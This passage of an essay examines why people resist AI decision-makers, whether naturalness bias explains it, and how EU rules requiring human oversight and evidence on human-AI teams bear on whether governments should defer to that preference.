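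Evalu8 is equally artificial whether it applies rules or writes them, so a dislike of everything artificial cannot explain why people accept it more when it applies them. A narrower naturalness bias could explain the difference if people think that humans should decide what is right but do not mind AI applying the rules. Hingston's findings about modified food fit this idea. A belief that moral judgment requires a mind would also lead to this difference.

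People also trust moral advice less when it comes from AI, even if the advice is identical. *People are skeptical of AI’s role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) describes research led by Jim Everett at the University of Kent. Participants were especially sceptical of AI advisers that gave utilitarian advice, which aims at the best result for the majority. Even participants who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future.

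That expectation makes the advisers less well matched than they seem, because a person who receives the same advice from a human and an AI may still expect the human to give better advice in the future.

### Comparing the explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people resist decisions by AI, but the experiments test some of them much better than others.

| Explanation | What researchers varied | Result |
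|---|---|---|
| AI lacks a mind | Whether a machine sounded emotional and claimed to have feelings | No significant change in acceptability |
| AI neglects a person's unique case | Whether the AI had an equal or better medical record | Preference moved from the human to the AI |
| Nobody is accountable | Nothing in these experiments | Not tested |
| Autonomous AI is a threat | Whether an AI was autonomous | More perceived threat, no effect on policy preferences |
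| Humans are too special for machines to score | Whether people earned money for judging how common their moral profile was | They still thought it rarer than it was |
| AI is unnatural | Nothing in these experiments | Not tested |

Much evidence links the lower acceptability of machine decisions to how people perceive machines' minds, but most of it is correlational. Bigman and Gray asked participants about agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel. Participants thought that machines had less of both than humans, and almost no capacity to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap in acceptability between human and machine decisions. In the surgery case with a good outcome, only the agency ratings explained a statistically significant share of the gap.

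The direct test gave the explanation less support. Bigman and Gray played 240 people a recording of the machine that would make the surgery decision. Some heard it say in a flat voice that it had no emotions, and others heard it say in an expressive voice that it did. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95 on a five-point scale, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test does not rule out the explanation, because people thought even the expressive machine felt very little.

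Bigman and Gray suspect that the emotional voice also unnerved people, cancelling out any benefit. A humanlike AI counsellor could have the same problem.

The idea that AI neglects what is unusual about a person fits the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, in which the need for personal treatment predicted a preference for humans. But therapy and fraud detection, for example, also differ in many other ways. The medical data that Pezzo and Beckstead reanalysed also limit how much this idea can explain. If patients mainly feared that AI would ignore their particular condition, AI's better average record should have reassured them only partly, but it reversed their preference.

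In *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon (2022) studied a related belief, that one's own moral values are unusual. The paper concerns AI systems that would observe people's behaviour and score traits such as loyalty and generosity. Participants answered questions about their moral values, which placed them in one of 16 profiles, and then guessed how common their own profile was. In the first group, 88% thought it was rarer than it was. Offering a second group money for accurate guesses did not remove the error.

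In a survey of 506 people, many thought that AI would be less accurate for unusual profiles. The more strongly people believed this, the worse they expected AI to do at scoring their own profile. In another survey, people found AI scoring more acceptable the better they expected the scores to be. These objections are instrumental because they concern whether the score would be right. Purcell and Bonnefon did not ask about human scorers, whom people might resent just as much. The payments changed the reward for guessing well but not how special people felt.

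The surgery experiment offers indirect evidence about accountability. People found the doctor's decision more acceptable even when the child recovered and there was no mistake to answer for. Accountability could still be a reason, because they may have been thinking of the next patient. Of the five qualities measured in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, reduced accountability had the smallest effect on acceptance.

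*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four experiments with 2,702 people. Autonomy increased the perceived threat from AI more than sentience did, but autonomy did not affect support for regulation. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people were more supportive of halting robotics research when a robot was autonomous. Neither result shows that feeling threatened makes people reject a particular decision made by AI.

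### The case for naturalness

None of these experiments measured how natural the decision-maker seemed to people, so none can show that perceived unnaturalness is why people are less accepting of AI decision-makers. That explanation rests on an analogy with drugs and food, and on the correlation between unnaturalness and acceptance in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues.

The analogy is closest in the choice between a doctor and a machine with equal success rates. If participants believed the figures, their choices show that they valued having a human decide. But this preference may have nothing to do with naturalness. Irlenbusch (2026) points out in *Human Trust in AI* that people may resist AI on principle, out of concern for human agency or dignity. A prisoner who finds it degrading for a machine to rule on his freedom might object just as strongly if he had never considered whether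 the machine was natural.

A lottery would separate naturalness from most of the other explanations. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two equally suitable patients, and can choose between them by drawing a name from a bowl or with a computer's random number generator. The odds are the same, neither method has a mind or considers the patients' circumstances, and the hospital is responsible either way. If people still preferred the bowl, naturalness would become a more plausible explanation. Researchers would have to convince participants that nobody could rig either method, because people can watch a hand draw a name but can't see a computer pick a number.

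## Requirements to keep a human in the loop

Many laws require a human in the loop when organizations use AI to make important decisions, meaning that a person must review, approve or be able to override the AI system's output. Supporters may expect this requirement to prevent mistakes, or may want someone to be held accountable for them. They may also value human involvement for its own sake, which is the only one of these reasons that could be naturalness bias.

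### What European law requires

One of the main rules is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents or the decision is necessary for a contract.

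Article 22 is an example of process-based regulation, because whether it applies to a decision depends on how an organization made it. Even if a bank's software makes fewer mistakes than its staff, the bank needs one of the exceptions to let the software decide alone.

The European Commission has proposed making it easier to use automated decisions. Under a draft from the EU Council (2026), which represents the member states, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position, so the changes were not yet law.

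Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
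- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. But when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

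These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's high-risk rules, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices.

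### Three reasons for wanting a human

The reasons for these rules lead to different tests of whether a rule works:

- Better outcomes: a person may catch the AI system's errors. This reason fails if human review does not reduce errors or make them less serious.
- Accountability: a person can answer for the decision. This reason fails if the reviewer has no real power over the decision, or if someone else could answer for it just as well.
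- Human presence: people may want a human involved even if the outcomes are no better and accountability is the same.

Article 14 relies mainly on the first reason, since its stated aim is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) found that policymakers also appeal to human dignity, which is closer to the third reason.

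People may want a human in the loop out of concern for dignity rather than naturalness bias. Researchers could separate the two by asking about decisions that do not judge anyone, such as the order in which a council repaints its bridges. If people still wanted a human to review an AI system's repainting schedule, even when the results and the responsible official would be the same without the review, concern for dignity would be an unlikely explanation and naturalness bias would be more plausible.

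### Whether human review improves outcomes

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They made two comparisons:

augmentation = performance of human and AI together − performance of the human alone

synergy = performance of human and AI together − performance of whichever is better alone

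When the AI system is better than the human, synergy measures what the human adds to it, so synergy is the relevant measure for a rule that requires human review. Augmentation can be large even if the human makes the AI system's results worse.

The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using almost entirely different studies. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

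| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever is better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 analysis, humans and AI working together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when humans were better at the task. When the AI was better, adding a human lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

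One of the experiments shows how this can happen. Participants did two of its tasks with AI systems that were equally accurate:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. If so, human review will help least where AI most outperforms people, and a reviewer who improves the results today may make them worse once the AI gets better.

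The 2026 figures are less certain than the large number of studies suggests. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of AI alone, and results varied widely. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when humans and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

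These experiments mostly test one kind of oversight. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing input from the AI. Article 14 also allows for a person who monitors a system and steps in only when something goes wrong. Such a person might do little for average accuracy but prevent a rare disaster.

People can sometimes improve on AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. People also did better with AI than alone on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, which suggests that they were not just copying its answers. But GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and people may have less to add to a stronger one.

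A trial with doctors gave the opposite result. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Requiring a doctor to make the final diagnosis would have lowered the score by 16 percentage points in this test, although written cases leave out much of what doctors do, such as examining patients.

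### Why reviewers miss errors

Green examined 41 policies and related documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that most people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. Reviewers sometimes trust the algorithm too much. Police in London, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they really were.

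Other reviewers override good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Frequent overrides therefore don't show that oversight works. Yet some official guidance says regulators should treat an algorithm's decisions as fully automated if humans agree with them too often. A reviewer should agree with a very accurate system nearly all the time, so such a rule could push reviewers to overturn correct decisions.

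The usual remedies have not worked well either. According to Green, explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after people are trained and told to check the algorithm. Sánchez describes a later trial in which incorrect AI advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Making overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, may therefore do little to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier also write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for the problem is split unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that use them.

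Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. After they began using AI routinely, that rate fell to 22.4% in the colonoscopies they still did without it. The study only compared the two periods, so something else that changed between them may explain the drop.

Some evidence supports human review. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Much of Green's other evidence concerns risk scores and forecasting tools that predate current AI systems. An AI system that can discuss its reasoning may be easier for people to question, or it may be more persuasive.

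Regulators could determine case by case whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseer has taken a course, but finding out whether the overseer reduces errors requires comparing the system's results with and without that person.

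### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, with final results published in January 2026, tested an arrangement in which AI reduced human review without removing it. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, one radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, with the software supporting their decisions.

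| Result | AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The third row follows from the first two. With AI support, for example, screening found 6.4 of the 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, or 80.5%. The difference in interval cancers, those found between screenings, could be due to chance. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

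The trial is good evidence for combining radiologists with AI, and it shows that a second radiologist is not always necessary. But no group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether the remaining radiologist improved or worsened the software's results. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

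Researchers can test AI working alone where regulators and doctors allow it. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which a system screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its work. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, meeting the targets set in advance for the US regulator.

### Whether a reviewer provides accountability

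A human reviewer gives people someone to hold responsible, but the reviewer often didn't cause the problem. Green argues that oversight rules shift the blame from the leaders who chose an algorithm to front-line staff with little power over it. A benefits officer with two minutes for each case could be blamed for a mistake in software they did not choose and cannot change.

Human review can also be a formality. Green argues that, read literally, Article 22 lets any nominal human involvement avoid the restriction on solely automated decisions, so an organization could pay someone to click "approve". None of the policies that call for "meaningful" oversight defines the term.

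Courts can place too much confidence in reviewers as well. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided that judges kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that judges have no reason to consult a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, while a score that does change sentences raises the concerns about errors and bias that led the court to insist on discretion.

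Green would instead make institutions responsible. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify doing so in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. The agency's leaders would be accountable whether or not a person reviewed each case, so accountability alone does not require a human in every decision.

### Slight adjustments

People may accept AI more readily if they keep some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) describes three experiments that tested this, run by the psychologists who had earlier found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. Participants could earn money by making forecasts, and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the experimenters severely restricted how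 much they could change.

The result fits the earlier prediction that even slight human contact could make a forecast more acceptable, much as naturalness ratings of milk and juice are insensitive to dose.

However, the wish for control is a simpler explanation, since participants were adjusting the forecasts themselves, with their own earnings at stake. The experiments on AI writing also count against a general effect of human contact. Readers in those experiments had no control over the writing, and they penalized stories that a person had written with AI's help about as much as stories by AI alone.

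An experimenter could separate the effect of control from that of human contact by having a stranger make the small adjustments. If participants were then as willing to use the algorithm as when they adjusted it themselves, human contact would be enough to explain their willingness. Control would be the explanation if they became more willing only when they made the adjustments themselves.

The experiments also give a practical reason to involve humans. Participants who could modify the algorithm performed better because they used it more. Their adjustments may have made its forecasts slightly worse, but many of them would otherwise have ignored it.

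### Whether people see mixed decisions as legitimate

Perceived legitimacy is how far people accept that a decision was made by a rightful procedure and should be obeyed. It matters to governments because people may resist even an accurate decision if they think a machine had no right to make it. Green cites research in which people considered decisions by algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanizing.

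Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) compared three ways of making political decisions in the European Union: by politicians alone, by AI alone, and by politicians and AI together. People thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. But they considered the process and results about as legitimate when politicians and AI decided together. They tended to see decision-making by AI alone as illegitimate.

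A preference for the natural could contribute to this pattern, but so could a belief in democracy. Voters can remove politicians but not an AI system, so the politicians in this experiment are accountable as well as human. Comparing AI with unelected human experts would remove part of that advantage.

The human's share of the decision may matter more here than it did in the forecasting experiments. Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues (2021) asked managers about decisions that gave different weights to human and machine judgment. Acceptance rose with the human's weight until humans had a clear majority, and then levelled off. If a small human role were enough, acceptance should have risen sharply at first and then changed little. Managers may simply want to keep their authority, but the result is a reason not to assume that a token reviewer will satisfy the public.

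### The price of human review

Requiring human review can increase errors. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an AI system decides applications for disability benefits and makes 4 errors in every 100 cases. When an official reviews each decision, the final results contain 5 errors in every 100.

Review can add errors because the official does two things. Let *c* be the share of the AI system's errors that the official corrects, and *o* the share of its correct decisions that the official wrongly overturns. Then

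errors after review = 4 × (1 − *c*) + 96 × *o*.

If the official corrects a quarter of the AI's 4 errors, 3 remain. If the official also overturns about 2.1% of the 96 correct decisions, that adds 2 new errors, for a total of 5. To reduce errors overall, the share of errors the official corrects would have to be more than 24 times the share of correct decisions the official overturns. This ratio rises as AI becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to overturn. For an AI system that made only 1 error per 100 cases, it would have to be more than 99.

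With 10,000 applications a year, the review causes 100 additional errors. It also requires officials' salaries and may delay decisions. Whether the review is justified despite these drawbacks depends on the reason for it.

Human review can reduce total harm even if it increases the number of errors, because some errors are more harmful than others. Suppose that one of the AI system's 4 errors is severe, such as cutting off someone's only income, and does ten times as much harm as a minor one. If a minor error counts as 1 unit of harm, the total is 10 + 3 = 13 units. If the official corrects the severe error but adds two minor ones, the number of errors rises to 5 but the harm falls to 5 units.

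**Greater acceptance.** Suppose that some applicants would refuse a decision by AI alone and insist on an official working without AI, who makes 8 errors per 100 cases. If a share *r* of applicants did this, the average number of errors would be

4 × (1 − *r*) + 8 × *r* = 4 + 4*r*.

This exceeds 5 when *r* is more than 25%. If everyone accepts the reviewed system, requiring review would then prevent errors, even though reviewed decisions are less accurate than decisions by AI alone. The calculation would not depend on why applicants refuse AI, so naturalness bias could make human review useful without being a good reason for it.

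The extra errors are hard to justify on grounds of accountability if the agency can take responsibility in a cheaper way. It could name a senior official who answers for the system, compensate people for mistakes and let applicants appeal to a human. Hearing appeals costs less than reviewing every case, but Green warns that it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom may not know they can appeal or may be unable to.

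**Human presence.** Human presence is the only one of these reasons left if the errors are equally serious, everyone would accept AI alone, and accountability is the same either way. The weight on naturalness (*w* in the sum from the first section), or on another value such as dignity, must then make up for the worse outcomes of human review. If an error costs an applicant the equivalent of £10,000, one more error per 100 cases costs the average applicant £100. Human review would be worth having only if a human's presence were worth at least £100 to the average applicant, before counting the officials' salaries.

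Some people might well accept more errors to keep a human involved, as some participants in the surgery experiment seemed to do when they chose a doctor over a much more accurate machine. But most of the harm falls on the 100 extra people who receive a wrong decision each year, and they may not be the ones who wanted a human involved.

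## Whether governments should defer to a preference for the natural

If naturalness bias explains some opposition to AI, governments have to decide whether to act on that part of it. One argument for ignoring it runs as follows:

1. Some people oppose uses of AI partly because AI seems unnatural.
2. Whether something is natural has little to do with how well it serves people's welfare.
3. Governments should give no weight to opposition that rests on something unrelated to welfare.
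4. Governments should therefore give no weight to opposition to AI so far as it rests on AI seeming unnatural.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it is meant to discredit an opinion by explaining where the opinion comes from. The conclusion follows from the three premises, but all three can be challenged.

### How much opposition there is to discount

The first premise has some support, since perceived unnaturalness predicted which uses of AI Americans rejected in the survey by Eriksson's team. But governments would also need to know how much opposition depends on perceived unnaturalness. A man who thinks an AI carer is both unnatural and likely to injure his mother would still object if it seemed natural, so his view that it is unnatural is no reason to discount his opposition.

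Most of the reasons people give for worrying about AI have no obvious link to nature. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. The first four statements in the table are about what using AI in science and technology will do.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It will have harmful unintended consequences | 69.5% | 11.1% |
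| It will make it too hard to say what is human | 64.4% | 18.6% |
| It will cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 59.4% | 18.9% |
| It will let us control nature in ways we shouldn't | 39.7% | 32.0% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 46.2% |
| Creating AI is wrong whatever its potential benefits | 26.5% | 49.5% |

The statement about nature drew much less agreement than the one about harm. Eom and colleagues describe Americans as sceptical of it, although more people agreed than disagreed. The statement also concerns what people might do to nature with AI, so someone could reject it and still find an AI judge unnatural. The statements about boundaries and about what is human are closer to an ideational objection, but people may have been thinking of surveillance or of chatbots that pose as people. About a quarter said that creating AI is wrong whatever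 its benefits, though the research on modified food suggests that many of them would not hold to that view.

In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a survey of 403 Americans, also from October 2025, about 16 concerns that the researchers had collected mostly from the internet. Participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of which involve people using AI to harm others. Unnaturalness was not on the list, which hints that people seldom give it as a reason, though the researchers may have overlooked it.

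Stated reasons can also hide a preference for the natural. People usually defend their preference for natural food on health grounds, and a bad feeling about AI could likewise make every risk seem larger. The answers in this second survey fit that possibility, because people who worried about one thing tended to worry about the rest, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation across the 16 concerns. However, as in the surveys of moral opposition to AI, several different attitudes could produce such a factor.

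Existing surveys are poorly suited to settling this question. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions, most of which ask what people know or believe about AI and few of which ask how they feel about it. The review identifies job losses as one of the most prominent perceived risks.

### Votes against data centres

Americans have also voted on data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI. On 3 November 2026, 41 local ballot measures in ten states proposed restrictions on data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in all but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

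The reported objections were mostly practical. Trapnell lists data centres' demand for water and electricity, their use of land, and noise from their cooling systems and generators. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concern about the economic impact of AI. Some people also object to subsidies. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that a sales tax exemption for data centres in Texas will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. A local organizer told Ruddock that rural residents resented this when officials were closing schools for lack of money.

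Four towns in Ohio banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. These bans apply whether a data centre runs chatbots or stores hospital records, so they fit a concern about resources better than a dislike of artificial minds.

These votes do not measure opposition across the country, because towns where many people already objected were probably more likely to hold a vote. The reasons come from news reports, and voters may have had others. Fortune (2026) reports that opposition has spread well beyond the roughly 8% of people who live near a data centre. Someone who lives a hundred miles away cannot be bothered by the noise but might be affected by higher electricity prices.

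Researchers could test whether an unstated dislike of AI adds to people's practical objections to data centres. They could describe a building with the same water use, noise and effect on bills to everyone, but tell half of them that it is an AI data centre and half that it is a cold-storage warehouse. If both groups opposed it equally, there would be no sign of an added effect from dislike of AI.

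### Whether naturalness tracks welfare

The second premise comes from Scott and Rozin, who argue that nature did not evolve to help or harm people. They report that 99.99% of the pesticides people eat, by weight, are ones plants make to defend themselves, and that these cause cancer at rates similar to commercial pesticides. They also cite an estimate that dietary supplements, many of which people assume are safe because they are natural, lead to about 23,000 American emergency room visits a year. They conclude that people should judge the risks and benefits of each product case by case.

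This evidence is about foods, medicines and chemicals. In debates about AI, "natural" usually means that a human does the job, and who does the job can affect welfare in ways that a vitamin's origin does not. For example, a human nurse may notice that a patient is frightened. Judging case by case would mean checking whether AI systems notice too, instead of assuming that the human makes no difference.

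The preference itself can also affect welfare. If a dying woman feels abandoned because a machine is looking after her, she is worse off, even if the feeling comes entirely from naturalness bias. A government that cares about welfare should count her distress like any other distress. It might also try to reduce the distress, since people may become used to AI carers.

### What a bias does and does not discredit

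The third premise is about what governments should do once they know that people hold an opinion because of a bias. Finding a bias does not show that the opinion is false. Someone who fears a mushroom only because it is ugly has a poor reason, but the mushroom may still be poisonous.

Probabilities make this clearer. Suppose that the other evidence gives an AI system a 20% chance of being seriously harmful, which is odds of 1 to 4. Someone then learns that the public finds the system unnatural. The odds should change as follows:

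new odds = old odds × (chance of this reaction if the system is harmful ÷ chance of this reaction if it is safe).

If the public is as likely to react this way to a safe system as to a harmful one, the fraction is 1 and the odds of harm stay at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The reaction is then no evidence of danger, but attributing it to bias doesn't lower that probability.

The other evidence about AI includes the opinions of people who build it. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Experts who give such warnings usually point to systems that pursue goals nobody intended, or to people who use AI as a weapon. These arguments could be mistaken, but they don't depend on anyone finding AI unnatural.

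### Correcting mistakes and respecting values

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes. He argues that public fears often come from mental shortcuts such as the affect heuristic, and favours a larger role for experts who weigh costs against benefits. The Cultural Cognition Project (2016), run by critics of this view, describes Sunstein's remedy as moving as much power as possible to expert agencies insulated from politics.

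Experts can correct an instrumental preference for a human doctor if it rests on a mistake, but an ideational preference is a value, so Sunstein's principle seems to require governments to respect it. The ideational preference, which evidence cannot shift, therefore has the stronger claim to deference, which is the opposite of the debunking argument's conclusion.

In terms of the sum from the first section, a government would replace people's beliefs about outcomes with the best available estimates and leave *w* alone:

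corrected preference for the human = (actual *E* of the human − actual *E* of the AI) + *w*.

Suppose that patients think a radiologist's readings are worth 4 units more than an AI system's, when they are actually worth 2 units less. If *w* is 1, the uncorrected preference for the radiologist is 4 + 1 = 5, and the corrected one is −2 + 1 = −1, which favours the AI. If *w* is 3, the corrected preference is −2 + 3 = 1, which still favours the radiologist. A government cannot apply the principle without some idea of *w*, which researchers have not yet measured for AI.

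Cost-benefit analysis may not capture a preference for the natural. Analysts often estimate values by asking what people would pay for something, and many people refuse to name a price or give an absurd one. Analysts usually discard these answers, which could exclude the people with the strongest moral objections to AI.

Sunstein's approach also works best when experts agree. In a 2015 Pew survey, 88% of scientists considered genetically modified food safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults, so officials who wanted to correct public opinion knew which view to promote. Experts on AI disagree about its most serious risks, so officials who sided with the optimists might replace one mistake with another.

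In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that Sunstein separates facts from values too neatly. Under their theory of cultural cognition, people tend to accept evidence about a risk when it suits their view of how society should be organized. Egalitarians, for instance, are quicker to believe that an industry is dangerous. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) concludes that a democracy cannot simply dismiss such beliefs as errors of reasoning. Similarly, someone who calls AI dangerous may partly be objecting to how much power a few companies have.

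But a government can take that objection seriously without accepting a false claim about accident rates. Kahan and Slovic concede that a democracy need not respect every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken. Their theory also works best for risks that divide people along cultural lines, and AI did not in the survey by Eom and colleagues, where about 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Respondents seemed to want some of what each side offers, since on average they thought 57% of the debate about AI policy should focus on science and 42% on the public's values.

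Some democratic theorists would reject the third premise because they think citizens may choose a procedure for its own sake. Many people would want a jury of fellow citizens to try them even if a panel of judges made slightly fewer mistakes. If voters understand that human judges make more errors than an AI system and still want human judges, it is not obvious that officials should overrule them.

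This argument is stronger when the people who choose the procedure also bear its risks. A patient who insists on a human radiologist mostly risks her own health, but voters who insist that human officers decide benefits claims may expose the applicants to more errors. Someone who wants to ban others from making AI art only because it is unnatural is asking the law to restrict them for a reason they may not share. A liberal government would normally want a further reason, such as harm to artists, before agreeing.

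### Caution about the unfamiliar

People may also oppose AI because it is new, and caution about new things can be sensible even when nobody has found a specific danger. Suppose that a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, adopting it now brings a benefit of 10 units, and adopting it after a year of tests brings 9. If it is dangerous, adopting it now causes a permanent loss of *L*, but the tests would reveal the danger in time. The expected values are

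adopt now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × *L*

wait: 0.9 × 9.

Waiting is better whenever *L* is more than 9. It would therefore be worth delaying an AI system that could cause a disaster, but not one that recommends films. Waiting would also be pointless if the tests could not reveal the danger.

This reasoning favours the familiar option, whether or not it is natural, and it supports trials and limits that last only until the evidence is in. Scott and Rozin add that later advances have often reduced the side effects of new technologies. AI is a harder case because companies replace their models so often, and one model's good safety record may be weak evidence about the next. A government could reasonably ask for new tests after a major change, on the grounds that the changed system is unfamiliar.

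### Whether deliberation changes people's views

Governments could give a group of citizens good evidence and time to discuss it, to find out what people would want if they knew the facts. Demands based on mistakes should weaken, and those that remained would be more likely to reflect people's values.

More thinking does not always bring people closer to the evidence. In an experiment by Kahan's team, participants had to work out what a table of results showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. When the same kind of table was about gun control, being good with numbers helped people much more if the right answer suited their politics. Deliberation could therefore push people further apart on a subject that already divides them.

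AI may be a more promising subject. In the United States, modified food is not a strongly partisan issue, and people who know more about science tend to agree with scientists about its safety. AI looked similar in late 2025, when neither October survey found much of a political divide in overall concern. This could change, as Democratic candidates in Texas and Ohio campaigned against data centres in the 2026 elections. Opposition comes from both parties, though. Fortune (2026) describes a Republican-led bill in South Carolina to restrict subsidies for data centres.

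Learning about AI might not reduce concern. Travis M. found no relationship between how much people said they knew about AI and how worried they were. Dreksler and colleagues report that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic, but can also be more worried about particular risks. Both findings come from comparing different people, so neither shows what would happen if the same people learned more.

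There is even less evidence on naturalness itself. A short appeal to reason reduced the preference for natural drugs, but its readers did not discuss anything with each other. There seems to be no study of whether deliberation makes AI seem less unnatural, or whether it leads people who still find AI unnatural to want fewer restrictions. Organizers of citizens' panels on AI could find out cheaply by asking members at the start and end how risky, useful and unnatural they consider each use, and what rules they want.

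### The precedent of modified crops

Governments have faced a similar choice over crops. The European Union long relied on process-based rules, which apply to a plant because of how breeders made it, and Canada on product-based rules, which apply because of the plant's traits.

In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that the EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms also covers plants made with newer gene-editing methods. These methods can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. Edited plants therefore needed the same approval as other genetically modified plants, even when ordinary breeding could have produced the same change.

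The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2023) holds that gene editing carries no inherent risk that would justify assessing the safety of every edited plant. It looks instead for traits that could cause harm, such as herbicide tolerance, which can lead to weeds that are hard to kill. It has assessed more than 90 herbicide-tolerant plants, over 25 of which came from conventional breeding. A rule that covered only genetically modified plants would have missed those. But Canada's system still depends partly on how a plant was made, because a plant with DNA from another species always needs authorization.

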